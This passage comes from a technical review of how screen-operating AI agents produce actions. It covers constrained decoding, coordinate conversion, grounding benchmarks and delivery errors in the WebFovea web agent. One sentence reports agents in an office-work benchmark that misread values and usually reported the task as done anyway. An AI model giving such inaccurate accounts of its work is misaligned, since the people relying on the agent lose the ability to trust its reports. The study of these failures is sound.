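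Suppose the model gives *tap* a probability of 0.40, *stop* 0.05 and an unlisted *search* action 0.55, and that the tokens split *stop* and *search* after the first letter. The letter "s" then has a probability of 0.60. The automaton allows it because *stop* starts with "s". After picking "s", the decoder has to block the rest of *search*, so only *stop* remains. The agent therefore stops in 60% of cases, although the model gave *stop* a probability of only 5%.

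A decoder that compared complete actions would discard *search* and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.45. *Tap* would get about 0.89 and *stop* about 0.11. Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually impractical, because the decoder would have to consider every valid way of finishing the output. For a short list of names, developers can avoid the problem more easily by choosing names that each start with a different token.

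*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with ordinary words. A model is about to describe a great or huge success, but the grammar allows neither adjective. The remaining words are all unlikely, but "real" is slightly more likely than the others, so the model produces "real disaster", which is valid under the grammar but false.

### A proof that masking helps, and its conditions

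According to Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, masking cannot make a correct answer less likely if certain conditions hold. Their proof follows from the formula above. The probability of a complete answer *Y* after masking is its original probability divided by the *Z* of every token along the way:

P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)

Each *Z* is at most one, so the division cannot lower the probability. The probability rises whenever the mask removes a token that the model might have written at some step of the correct answer. In the `open_app` example, the probability of the correct swipe rises from 0.15 to 0.30.

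The proof compares masked and unmasked output with the same prompt, expected format and reasoning already written. It also requires that at least one allowed token has a positive probability at every point, and that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. The last condition fails when the action list lacks the action that the situation requires, such as asking the user which contact they mean when two have the same name.

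Accuracy also counts an unreadable answer and a wrong answer as equally bad, although on a phone only the wrong answer is carried out. Without a mask, the model in the example produces the right action in 15% of cases, a wrong but valid one in 35%, and something the executor rejects in 50%. The mask doubles both its accuracy, to 30%, and the chance that it does something wrong on the device, to 70%.

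Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They distinguished format constraints from "validity constraints", which use knowledge about the task to exclude impossible answers. One task was to join the last letters of four words, and the validity constraint required exactly four letters. Validity constraints produced gains of up to 17.4%, and did so more consistently than format constraints. The evidence for them comes mainly from this task and a version with eight words. In an action list, the closest equivalent is a range for coordinates, which stops the model from tapping outside the screen but does not give it the button's location.

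Masking can also interfere with reasoning if it begins too early. In the four-word task, four of six models did clearly better when they reasoned freely and then gave the masked answer in a second call than when they had to reason inside a JSON field. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this gap to the prompt, which asks for a different kind of text, rather than to the mask. Forcing models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics problems, but it lowered one model's score by 6.6% on a set of competition problems.

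When a screen agent reasons before acting, a schema can constrain only the action and leave the reasoning free. *SpecGUI* (Lu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) does this to speed up the agent. A small model drafts the next tokens, and the schema corrects the draft during the action part. The main model then checks the draft and can reject it, so the schema does not force the final output.

### Correct form and wrong content

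Constrained decoding removes nearly all structural errors in small models' output. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or writing function calls. Without constrained decoding, four models failed to produce valid output on one to three tasks each (78.6% to 92.9% valid), and the fifth made no structural errors. With constrained decoding, all five produced valid output on every task.

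On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text (`"4.98"`) where the schema required numbers. When the mask blocked the quotation marks, both models wrote the right numbers, and their scores on this task rose from zero to full marks. A mask would similarly help an agent that puts its coordinates in quotation marks.

Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model wrote only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema accepted a single call as complete. A different model wrote both calls under one of the two constraint programs, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The output was still valid because the field was present and had the right type. The content of free text in a *type* action is similarly unchecked, so even stray tokens can end up in a web page.

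The constraint doesn't have to slow the agent much. Of the two programs Chavan tested, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and usually slowed the model's output by less than 4%. Outlines took two to five seconds per schema on average and slowed most models by 9% to 13%. If the agent's action list stays the same throughout a run, the preparation time matters little because the software can prepare the schema once at the start.

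Constrained decoding can also exclude actions that cannot be correct. The *T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to label the actions in tutorial videos, producing training data for screen agents. The model sometimes gave an action a label from the wrong kind of device, such as a phone swipe on a web page. The developers therefore gave it a separate schema for each platform that allowed only that platform's actions. This satisfies the main condition of the proof as long as the pipeline identifies the platform correctly. However, the schema constrains the model that labels the videos, not an agent operating a device.

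### A schema that blocks every tool call

A schema can also block an agent's actions by accident. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) noticed that an agent in commercial use had stopped calling its tools. It had tools for finding information but was also required to produce a final report in JSON. They then tested seven models on tasks that needed outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate, with five runs per condition.

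When given only tools, every model called them in every run. When the JSON schema was also active, the six open-weight models called no tools, while GPT-5.4-mini still called them in every run. A schema with one to three fields had the same effect as one with more than twenty. A setting that required tool calls did not restore them.

Li and colleagues traced the cause through the software that ran the models. The Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket. The schema required the reply to begin with a curly bracket, so the decoder set the probability of the tag to zero. Further training could not help, because the decoder does this after the model has calculated its probabilities. Li and colleagues traced only the Qwen format, but the other models may have failed for a related reason.

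A program that checked only the format would have missed some of the failures. One model filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and others wrote in the JSON that a search was necessary but did not run one.

The researchers solved the problem by splitting the work into two calls. The model first uses its tools without a schema, then writes the report with the schema but without tools. This required one more call, but tool use rose from 0% to 100%. The study is evidence against applying a report schema to a reply that also has to contain actions, but not against using a schema made for the actions themselves. It is compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues because the correct output here violated the constraint.

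### Declining to act when the list allows it

A harder case is when the list includes the right answer but the model still chooses it less often. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether models could still decline to call a tool under constrained decoding. *The Format Tax*, an earlier paper by other researchers, had found that asking models for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and that enforcing the format lowered it by only 1.6 more. That paper had left out function calls, where a constraint determines which answers are possible as well as how the model writes them.

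Lee drew 200 matched pairs of test cases from MetaTool, a collection of user requests and tools. The two cases in a pair share the same request, but each has its own list of ten tools. One list includes a suitable tool, which the model should name. The other doesn't, so the model should answer "None". The prompt explained this option every time.

Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered each item in English and Korean under three conditions:

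- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- **One line:** the model could write anything, but the software stopped it at the end of the first line.
- **List:** the model had one line and could write only one of the ten tool names or "None".

The middle condition is important because a constraint both limits the words the model can use and ends the answer early. Someone comparing only free and constrained output would attribute both effects to the list of words. The experiment repeated every item five times, for a total of 36,000 requests.

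When none of the tools fitted, the models correctly declined this often:

| Model and language | Free | One line | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% |

When one of the tools did fit, they named it this often:

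| Model and language | Free | One line | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 26.0% | 16.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 18.5% | 6.0% | 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 33.8% | 34.0% | 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 30.9% | 30.5% | 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 12.9% | 66.6% | 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 6.0% | 55.2% | 68.7% |

Compared with free output, the list made the models better at choosing a tool in all six rows but worse at declining in four, by 8.8 to 29.5 points. The other two rows showed no clear change in declining. Averaged over both kinds of item, accuracy rose by 7.7 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement.

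The results for the smallest model in Korean show why Lee needed the middle condition. The model lost 20.0 points in declining when its answer was stopped after one line, then regained 19.5 when it was also limited to the list of allowed words. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown a drop of half a point and hidden both effects.

Lee also examined the 698 cases in which the list turned a wrong answer into a correct "None". In 545 of them, the output without the list had contained no readable answer. None of the 698 was a case where the model had already declined correctly but lost the point to a scoring rule. The list mostly replaced unreadable text with readable text, so Lee calls the effect repair rather than improvement. Compared with free output, the list also shifted the models towards naming a tool.

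The scoring probably explains this result, since "None" was on the list and the proof shows that masking cannot make an allowed answer less likely. Without the list, Lee accepted any answer that mentioned "None" before any tool, so "I would answer None" was correct. The list permits only the bare word, so it blocks that sentence at "I", and the most likely remaining token may belong to a tool name. If so, the model names a tool instead of giving an answer that Lee would have accepted without the list.

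In an unplanned analysis, Lee compared the loss on each item with the probability that the mask had removed from the first token. This probability strongly predicted the loss above about 0.48, but did not predict it below that point. An agent's software could record this probability and treat a high value as a warning. In the `open_app` example, it is 0.50.

The models received the prompts as plain text to continue, not in the chat format their developers had trained them to use. In a separate check with unconstrained output, 48.5% of the smallest model's English answers were unreadable when the prompts were plain text, compared with 1.8% in chat format. The balance of repair and loss could therefore be quite different in a normal application. All results also come from one set of decoding software, and other programs may apply constraints differently.

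### What this suggests for a stop action

A stop action resembles "None" in that it is the only listed choice that leaves the device alone. If masking similarly shifts a screen agent towards acting, the agent could carry on after finishing a task even though *stop* is available. For example, a model might be about to write "The alarm is set, so I can stop". A mask that applies from the first token blocks this sentence and may leave *tap* as the most likely action. Letting the model reason first and masking only the action reduces this risk, because the model writes its conclusion before the mask applies.

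Lee's experiment does not show that this happens, because it tested small text models that chose once from ten tools, without screenshots or a history of earlier steps. Realising at the start that no tool fits is also a different task from recognising on the tenth screenshot that the alarm is on. Screen agents do stop too early and too late, but those errors can have other causes, such as misreading the screen. Masking could also have the opposite effect, as in the two worked examples, where it made *stop* more likely.

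Developers could test their own agent by collecting screenshots from finished and unfinished tasks and having the model choose an action for each, with and without the mask. They would need to count missed stops and premature stops separately, because in a combined total an improvement in one could obscure a worsening in the other, as happened with Lee's models.

### Training the model to fit the list

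Masking distorts the output less if the model already prefers actions on the list, because it removes less probability. Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters to work within a grammar, without giving them any correct answers. Each model wrote outputs within the grammar, and an unchanged copy of it scored them. An output scored well if it was likely given the input and the copy could reconstruct the input from it. On three text tasks, such as finding names in news articles, the training improved constrained output by 9.8 points on average.

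Zhao and colleagues trained a screen agent, Qwen3.8 27B, on about 300,000 recorded example steps, a tenth of which came from their 126 software set-ups. Its average score rose from 63.2 to 68.3, and it improved in 95 of the set-ups. They did not train a second model without the steps from these set-ups, so the gain may come from extra practice in operating a desktop. The training data also included every set-up in the test, so the results don't show how well the model would handle an action list it had never seen.

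## Coordinates, and whether the tap lands

A tap in the correct format can still hit the wrong thing. Suppose the agent setting the alarm has to tap the plus button, a circle 160 pixels wide with its centre at (540, 2000). It can fail in three ways:

| Cause | Target the model picks | Point the model writes | Point the phone receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong element | The alarm for 6:30 | (540, 700) | (540, 700) |
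| Wrong point | The plus button | (540, 1850) | (540, 1850) |
| Wrong delivery | The plus button | (540, 2000) | (405, 1500) |

A model that picks the wrong element has misinterpreted the screen or the task, while one that gives a wrong point has identified the right element but not its exact position. In the last row, the model's answer is right, but the software converts it wrongly. Delivery also fails if the device doesn't respond to a touch in the right place.

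The fix for a failed tap depends on the cause. Developers need a better model if the model chose the wrong button, or a corrected executor if the executor converted the coordinates incorrectly. To tell the causes apart, they have to record the target the model selected, the coordinates it output and the coordinates the device received.

In *GUI-PRISM*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report figures that help to distinguish choosing the wrong element from tapping the wrong point. They tested models on recorded phone steps from AndroidControl, using one instruction that gave only the overall task and another that described the next step. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, placed its point inside the recorded target 57.0% of the time when given only the task and 71.3% when given the step. Their own model's rate rose from 72.6% to 89.2%.

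A description of the step largely determines which element to tap, so the gains of 14 to 17 points suggest that choosing the wrong element causes a large share of the misses. Some of those choices may have been valid alternatives to what the person in the recording did. When the model knows the step, most of the remaining misses are errors in locating the element. The comparison uses 223 examples with a target point.

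### Pixels, 0 to 1 and 0 to 1000

On the phone in the alarm example, 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, the three scales mentioned earlier give the same point these coordinates:

| Scale | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Pixels | (540, 600) |
| 0 to 1 | (0.5, 0.25) |
| 0 to 1000 | (500, 250) |

To convert a relative scale to pixels, the executor divides each coordinate by the top of the scale, *R*, and multiplies it by the width *W* or height *H* of the screen:

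x in pixels = x / R × W

y in pixels = y / R × H

On a 1080 × 2400 pixel screen, the point (500, 250) on the 0 to 1000 scale converts to x = 500 / 1000 × 1080 = 540 and y = 250 / 1000 × 2400 = 600.

If the executor skips the conversion and taps (500, 250), the tap lands 40 pixels too far left and 350 pixels too high. The horizontal error may go unnoticed on a wide button, so the model can appear to misjudge only vertical position.

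The order of the two numbers can also differ. One prompt in *Beyond Syntax* (2025), a study of how to train phone agents, uses the 0 to 1 scale with the vertical coordinate first, so the same point becomes [0.25, 0.5]. An executor that reads the horizontal coordinate first would tap (270, 1200), and a format check would not catch the mistake because it accepts either order.

The 0 to 1000 scale loses little precision. One unit is 1.08 pixels horizontally and 2.4 pixels vertically on this phone, and about 3.8 pixels horizontally on a monitor 3,840 pixels wide. Google's sample code for its computer-use tool rounds down to a whole pixel, which adds an error of less than one pixel. The code also converts a horizontal value of 1000 to 1080, but the phone's columns run from 0 to 1079, so an executor should cap the result at the last column.

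Relative scales have the advantage that they don't depend on the size of the screenshot. With pixels, the model and the executor may be counting on different images, because the software often shrinks a screenshot before the model receives it. The executor then has to scale the answer back up:

x on the screen = x in the image × width of the screen / width of the image

The same applies to the height.

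### How accurately models find a target

In a grounding benchmark, a model receives a screenshot and an instruction that refers to one element, and returns a point. ScreenSpot-Pro is a hard one, with 1,581 English examples from professional programs on high-resolution screens, where controls are small and close together. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* lists Visual Studio Code, Photoshop and Premiere among the programs. The overall average weights every target equally, so PyCharm, with 78 targets, counts for almost twice as much as VMware Fusion, with 41.

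A point is a hit if it falls inside the rectangle that the benchmark's creators drew around the target, according to *GUI-Lens* (2026), which describes a method for finding small elements. A point on the edge of a button therefore counts as much as one in its centre, and a point just outside the rectangle is a miss even if the real program would have accepted it.

These are some of the results from 2026:

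| Model | Type or set-up | Hits on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | general-purpose, no tools | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens | general-purpose, zooms in by cropping | 87.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | general-purpose, no tools | 87.3% |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | specialised in operating screens | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general-purpose, no tools | 76.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | general-purpose | 68.9% |

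The scores for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model. The Fable score is from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the scores for UI-Venus-2 and Qwen. The GUI-Lens score comes from a table in *MHVF* (2026), a study of another search method.

Small differences between these sources do not establish a ranking. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking* (2026) describes an attempt by the developers of MAI-UI, another model for operating screens, to reproduce published grounding scores. It reports that the results depend on details companies rarely publish, such as the coordinate system, the image resolution, the prompt and whether the model could zoom in. A low score can therefore result partly from a delivery error in the test itself.

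Small models have particular trouble with small targets. *Seg2Click* (2026) presents a model that predicts the clickable area instead of a single point. Enlarging the model from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters raised accuracy by 13.9 points on targets covering at most 0.01% of the screenshot, but by only 4.6 points on targets covering more than 0.1%. A square covering 0.01% of a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel monitor is about 29 pixels wide. The plus button in the alarm example covers about 0.8% of the phone's screen, so ScreenSpot-Pro probably underestimates how well models tap on phones. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, Liu and Gao's GUI-PRISM hit 99.0% of text targets and 89.6% of icons on phones.

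Zooming in also helps. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method in which the model inspects selected parts of the screen more closely before answering. The method raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by an average of 18.4 points across three models. For icons in computer-aided design programs, Qwen3-VL improved from 14.1% to 40.6%, so it still missed more than half. The best result on UI-Vision, another grounding benchmark, was only 44.7%.

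Zooming adds a conversion, because the model gives a point within the cropped image. The executor must scale that point to the size of the crop and add the coordinates of the crop's top left corner. Suppose the crop is the lower right quarter of the phone screen, which starts at (540, 1200), and the model answers (500, 500) on the 0 to 1000 scale. The correct point is (540 + 270, 1200 + 600), or (810, 1800). If the executor doesn't add the corner's coordinates, the tap lands at (270, 600), in the upper left quarter of the screen. Zooming also can't find the target if the first step selects the wrong part of the screen to enlarge.

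### From benchmark hits to finished tasks

The alarm task takes six taps. GPT-6 Astra hits 92.7% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, and at that rate it would land all six taps 63% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol hits 76.9% and would land all six 21% of the time. Real agents do better because most of their targets are larger than the benchmark's and they can correct a miss.

Clicking was hardly a problem for the strongest models in recent tests of office work. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The best three models scored 98%. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, lost no points to browser actions. Most lost points came from values the agents misread on the screen, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway.

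Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed. The verdict was wrong in 15.3% of these runs, because the checker had rejected a valid result or the task was broken. In the genuine failures, agents made more errors in planning and checking results than in carrying out actions and finding targets.

Agents still misplace clicks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals to find out where agents go wrong, and click errors were among the main types of failure. Its agents worked in a wider range of desktop programs than the three office applications.

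Benchmarks also differ in whether refusing can be the right answer. VenusBench-GD includes instructions that can't be carried out on the screen shown, and the model should respond to these by declining to give a point. An agent that always returns a point will tap something even when its target is missing. UI-Venus-2-27B scored 80.1% on the benchmark overall.

### WebFovea: right points, wrong clicks

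*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) documents delivery errors in detail. WebFovea is a web agent that came second in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, a contest in which agents start at a given address, operate a live website to find information and submit one answer, with no partial credit. WebFovea sees only screenshots and acts mainly through pixel coordinates. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions in all four official submissions.

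Han divides each step into four stages:

| Stage | What has to go right | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The software reads the action the model intended | The software typed stray tokens into search boxes |
| Execution | The intended action happens on the page | Every click landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates |
| Feedback | The model learns what happened | The software reported a successful click as having no effect |
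| Observation | The model sees the information it needs | A chart showed its values only under the mouse pointer |

The clicks missed because the model and the software were using different image sizes. The organisers had given every team starting code written for a different model. That code took a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and treated the model's answer as a point on that image. But the programming interface Han used to call the model first shrank the image to about 1,440 by 810. The model gave correct points for the smaller image, and the software used them unchanged on the larger page.

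The log of the first full run recorded 1,312 clicks, none of them to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810. Han then sent the model a test image with six markers at known positions. To match those positions, Han had to multiply the model's answers by 1.324 horizontally and 1.350 vertically, both close to 4/3. When Han sent an image of 1,440 by 810 pixels instead, the factors were 1.010 and 0.993, so the answers needed almost no correction.

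On a film database, for example, the model aimed at the "Movie" button and wrote (284, 396). Multiplying by 4/3 gives (379, 528), which is on the button. Without the conversion, the click lands about 160 pixels away. Skipping the conversion makes a click miss by a quarter of the target's distance from the top left corner of the page. A click meant for a button 40 pixels from that corner lands only 10 pixels off and may still work, while one meant for a button in the bottom right corner lands about 550 pixels off. Someone watching the agent could easily conclude that the model was bad at finding things.

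Han solved this by shrinking every screenshot to at most 1,440 by 810 pixels before sending it, then scaling the returned coordinates by the ratio between the page and the image. On a real page, the agent then came within 5 pixels of three targets it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. On 24 development tasks, the version with this fix solved 20, including all 8 that the earlier version had solved. The share of tasks that reached the step limit fell from 67% to 4%.

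That version also contained other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the coordinates, because misplaced clicks had kept agents repeating themselves until they reached the limit. The real gain may be larger, because the old version could also open web addresses directly, which raised its score, and the new one could not.

### Clicks that do nothing

Some clicks landed in the right place and still had no effect. The browser draws the options of a standard dropdown menu outside the page, so they never appeared in the screenshot. In one task the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up. Han added a *select* action, which takes the menu's position and an option's name and sets that option directly. If the name differs slightly from the one in the menu, as with "Vietnam" and "Viet Nam", the software looks for a close match.

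Typing could fail silently too. The browser sends keystrokes to whichever field has the cursor, so if the preceding click is slightly off, the text goes somewhere else or nowhere. In 15 of 70 development tasks, the model entered the same text more than once. A new *fill* action finds the field at the given point, clears it, types the text and reads back what the field contains. The prompt had also told the model to end its text with a line break to press Enter, but the executor never pressed the key, which affected 79 of 356 *type* actions.

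Ordinary clicks sometimes had no effect in embedded frames, which are pages displayed inside other pages. Han tested one frame near the bottom of the window using a script without a model. Three simulated mouse clicks did nothing, but a click sent directly to the element inside the frame worked. The executor now tries the direct method when the ordinary one changes nothing. This let the agent choose Bolivia from a list in an embedded dashboard, in a task that no earlier version had solved.

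The stray tokens came from a parsing problem. The model sometimes ended its reply with the special markers that separate turns in a chat, and the software typed them into the page. On one statistics site, a search for the marker found nothing. The model identified the cause in its reasoning but kept writing the marker until it ran out of steps. Each reply was added to the history for the next step, which encouraged repetition.

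These markers appeared in 15 of 305 runs, or 4.9%. The success rate was 7.7% in the affected runs that Han could score and 41.7% in the others. The markers may not have caused all of this difference, since they may be more common in runs that are already going badly. A filter to remove them, applied to 7,705 recorded steps, changed all 551 affected steps and no others.

### The rise from 31.0 to 57.0

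The organisers tested each submission on 100 hidden tasks:

| Date in 2026 | Score | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| August 29 | 31.0 | coordinate conversion, *select*, *hover* |
| August 31 | 41.0 | text search on the page, *back*, better distribution of tasks |
| September 1 | 46.0 | removal of stray tokens, *fill*, pressing Enter |
| September 2 | 57.0 | clicks in embedded frames, 80 steps per task, repeated calls after model errors |

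The coordinate fix was already in the first submission, so it contributed nothing to the rise from 31.0 to 57.0. The evidence for the fix is the comparison on 24 development tasks. Better actions also don't account for the whole rise. The first submission ran out of time after 79 tasks, and Han estimates that about seven of the ten points gained in the second submission came from finishing more tasks, and three from answering more accurately.

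Han also acknowledges other limits. Each submission combined several changes, so the scores do not isolate any one of them. Han never submitted the organisers' original code with the same model, so there is no official score for the agent without the fixes. In local tests, the unfixed agent solved none of ten tasks. The tests of single components used 1 to 24 tasks. Live websites change from day to day, and each official score comes from one run. All results come from one model, and other models may not share its stray markers or its image limit.

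With 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about five points from chance alone. If the runs are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about seven points. Chance can't easily explain the total gain of 26 points, but it could easily explain the five-point gain between the second and third submissions. The study is therefore good evidence that the software around a model can greatly affect its score, but weaker evidence about which repairs matter most.

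### Telling the model whether its action worked

The next screenshot often shows whether a tap worked, but a setting may change without a visible sign, or the screen may be slow to update. Developers can therefore have the software compare the device's state before and after each action.

In AndroidLab, Xu and colleagues measure the "reasonable operation ratio", the share of actions after which the screen changed. This detects taps on empty space but not taps on the wrong button, which change the screen too. It also counts successful actions with no visible effect, such as copying text, as failures.

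Han compares properties of the page before and after a click, including its address, title, number of elements, text length, scroll position and the field with the cursor. It doesn't compare images because clocks and moving advertisements can change them even when the click does nothing. If none of the properties changes, the software reports this to the model, names the element at the click point and states whether it is clickable. This can show that the click was in the wrong place, for example if the model aimed at a button and the software names the background.

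At first the comparison covered only the main page, so when a click in an embedded frame worked, the software reported no detectable change and the model abandoned the right action. Wrong feedback can therefore be worse than none. Han then extended the check to the frames. The check also missed when one tooltip replaced another of the same length, until Han had it compare the text itself for charts and similar elements.

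Correct feedback alone did not stop the agent from repeating actions that had no effect. In ten tasks where this happened, the agent solved none with or without the notes, and took 400 steps in total either way. The model mentioned the notes in its reasoning but still repeated the action. Han responded by adding hard limits to the executor, which rejects some actions after a set number of uses and returns the reason. Ending a task after six steps without a change rescued no tasks and stopped one that would have succeeded.

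The experiments by Zheng and colleagues described earlier had a better outcome. A second model call compared the screenshots after each action, and removing this check lowered the success rate on MobileWorld from 55% to 48%. Their check also told the agent whether the action had achieved its purpose, while Han's notes reported only whether anything had changed. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this may not be why the results differed.

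### Other ways to name a target

Developers can replace or supplement raw coordinates in several ways:

| Method | What it fixes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered elements | Wrong points and most conversion errors | Elements without a number, drags, crowded screens |
| A description beside the point | Nothing directly, but it makes the cause of an error easier to find | The description and the point can disagree |
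| A description sent to a separate grounding model | Wrong points, if the second model is better at finding things | Vague descriptions, extra time |
| Direct prediction of the action | Slow output and malformed coordinates | Wrong elements, faulty delivery, actions outside the fixed set |

With numbered elements, as in AppAgent, the model picks a number from the screenshot. In AndroidLab, the numbers correspond to a list from Android that gives each element's position. One entry is a label reading "Alarm", with corners at (84, 209) and (289, 303). If the model picks that entry's number, the executor can calculate the centre, (186.5, 256), and tap there. The model never writes a coordinate, so it cannot misplace one, but it can still pick the wrong number.

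The method depends on a complete list of the elements on screen. Some programs, including many games and maps, draw their whole interface as a single picture, so Android has no separate buttons to list. A visual program can look for elements in the screenshot instead, but it may miss some. The numbers and frames can also cover small details. When the MAI-UI developers tested the method, they also gave each model the unmarked screenshot so that it could see what the labels covered.

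A number also refers to a whole element, so it can't easily specify a place inside one. The numbered-element prompt in *Beyond Syntax* tells the model that it cannot drag and therefore cannot select arbitrary text. A model needs coordinates to move a slider to 70% or mark a spot on a map.

In Google's tool, the model writes a short "intent" beside each point, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." The sample executor prints this text and then clicks on the coordinates, so the text does not correct a wrong point, but it does record which element the model was targeting. If the text names the search box and the click opens an advertisement, the model chose the right element, and the error lies in the coordinates or in how the click was delivered. A developer could have the executor compare the text with the name of the element at that point before clicking.

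Such a description may not match the action. Liu and colleagues show a case in which GUI-Libra, another model for operating screens, wrote that it would specify Guangzhou as the destination, but then only clicked the right field without entering the city's name.

A model can also describe the target instead of giving its coordinates, and a second model, trained for grounding, then finds it on the screen. In the results collected by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 combined with a grounding model matched 68.0% of recorded phone actions, compared with 66.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B on its own. On recorded web actions, Qwen3-VL-8B did better, with 43.8% compared with 40.1% for the combination. If the description is "the Delete button" and every row of a table has one, the second model has no basis for choosing the right row.

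### Predicting the action without writing it

GUI-PRISM, published in November 2026, selects most of its actions from fixed options instead of writing them as text. One part of the model scores each of thirteen action types, including click, scroll, wait and terminate. Two other parts divide the screen into 512 columns and 512 rows and pick one of each. The language model generates only open-ended text, such as a message or the name of an app, in the usual way.

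This makes the agent faster. Qwen3-VL-8B took about 31 tokens and 2.55 seconds on average to write a phone action, while GUI-PRISM took 0.93 seconds. GUI-PRISM also improved accuracy on complete phone actions from 66.2% to 71.0%, but the gain on web actions was only 0.7 points. A click has no brackets or field names for the model to get wrong, so the malformed coordinates described in the previous section cannot occur.

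If a model chooses the column and row of a tap separately, it can combine the column of one plausible button with the row of another. With buttons at (200, 300) and (800, 900), for example, it could tap (200, 900), where there is no button. GUI-PRISM therefore chooses the action type first, then makes an initial estimate of the column and uses it to predict the row. A simplified version with independent predictions was 33.0% accurate on phone actions. Making the later predictions depend on the earlier ones raised accuracy to 60.3%, although the gain also includes the effect of basing the location on the action type.

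The grid is coarser than the 0 to 1000 scale. Neighbouring rows are about 4.7 pixels apart on the phone in the alarm example, which hardly matters for a button 160 pixels wide. On a monitor 3,840 pixels wide, neighbouring columns are about 7.5 pixels apart, so the nearest grid point can be almost 4 pixels from the centre of a tiny icon. In the main grounding comparison, on ScreenSpot-v2, GUI-PRISM scored 95.1% and took 0.8 seconds per answer, while UI-Venus-1.5-8B, a text-based model, scored 95.9% and took 1.4 seconds. These results do not show how well the method handles the small controls in ScreenSpot-Pro.

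With direct prediction, a tap can still miss because the model picks the wrong element or the executor makes an error converting the point to pixels. A fixed set of outputs also makes the action list harder to change. Developers would have to extend and retrain part of the model to add a fourteenth action, whereas a text-based model may be able to use a new action described in the prompt.

### Why exact reference points make an agent brittle

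Developers often train screen agents to reproduce recorded actions. If the person in the recording tapped (540, 2000), training rewards the model for writing exactly those numbers. A tap at (545, 2000) would open the same dial, but the usual training method treats it as an error, just like a tap in the far corner of the screen.

A model can learn to associate a screen with a fixed point instead of locating the button. If a banner later pushes the plus button down by 200 pixels, from (540, 2000) to (540, 2200), a model that has memorised the old position taps the banner or an empty space.

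*Beyond Syntax* expresses this as a formula. Suppose a model gives each recorded action a probability of *γ*, which training pushes towards 1. By the earlier formula for independent steps, it completes *n* steps on familiar screens with probability γⁿ. If the layout shifts and the model still prefers the old actions, at most 1 − γ remains for the new correct one, so the chance of success is no more than

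(1 − γ)ⁿ

With a *γ* of 0.98, a ten-step task succeeds 82% of the time on familiar screens and almost never after the shift. A model that assigns more probability to the old action succeeds less often after the shift.

Real agents are less fragile than this because they see the new screenshot and can often follow a button that has moved. The proof assumes that the model does not shift probability to the new action, which amounts to assuming that it has memorised the old one. The proof describes the worst case and does not show how often that case occurs.

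The study's alternative is to train on the effect of an action. A second model predicts how the screen would change after the agent's action and after the recorded action, then rates the similarity of the two changes from 0 to 1. Taps at (540, 2000) and (545, 2000) should both receive full credit, and so should opening an app by name instead of tapping its icon. However, the rating depends on accurate predictions. If the second model fails to predict that a button deletes a file without confirmation, it may rate a harmful tap as equivalent to a harmless one.

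In training runs on tasks from Android in the Wild, two existing methods learned faster and reached higher final success rates with this rating added. The runs started from the same model, so the comparison is fairer than one between finished agents. But the versions with the rating also received reference actions from Gemini, a much stronger model, and some of the improvement may have come from those examples.

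Training on long explanations can also make an agent's taps less accurate. Yang and colleagues trained GUI-Libra on steps with an average of 210 tokens of reasoning. An action takes only about 30 tokens, so a wrong coordinate has little effect on the total training loss. They gave more weight to action and coordinate tokens and mixed in examples without reasoning. These changes and a later stage of reinforcement learning together raised the success rate of their 8-billion-parameter model on AndroidWorld by 12.2 points.

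## The stop action: ending at the right moment

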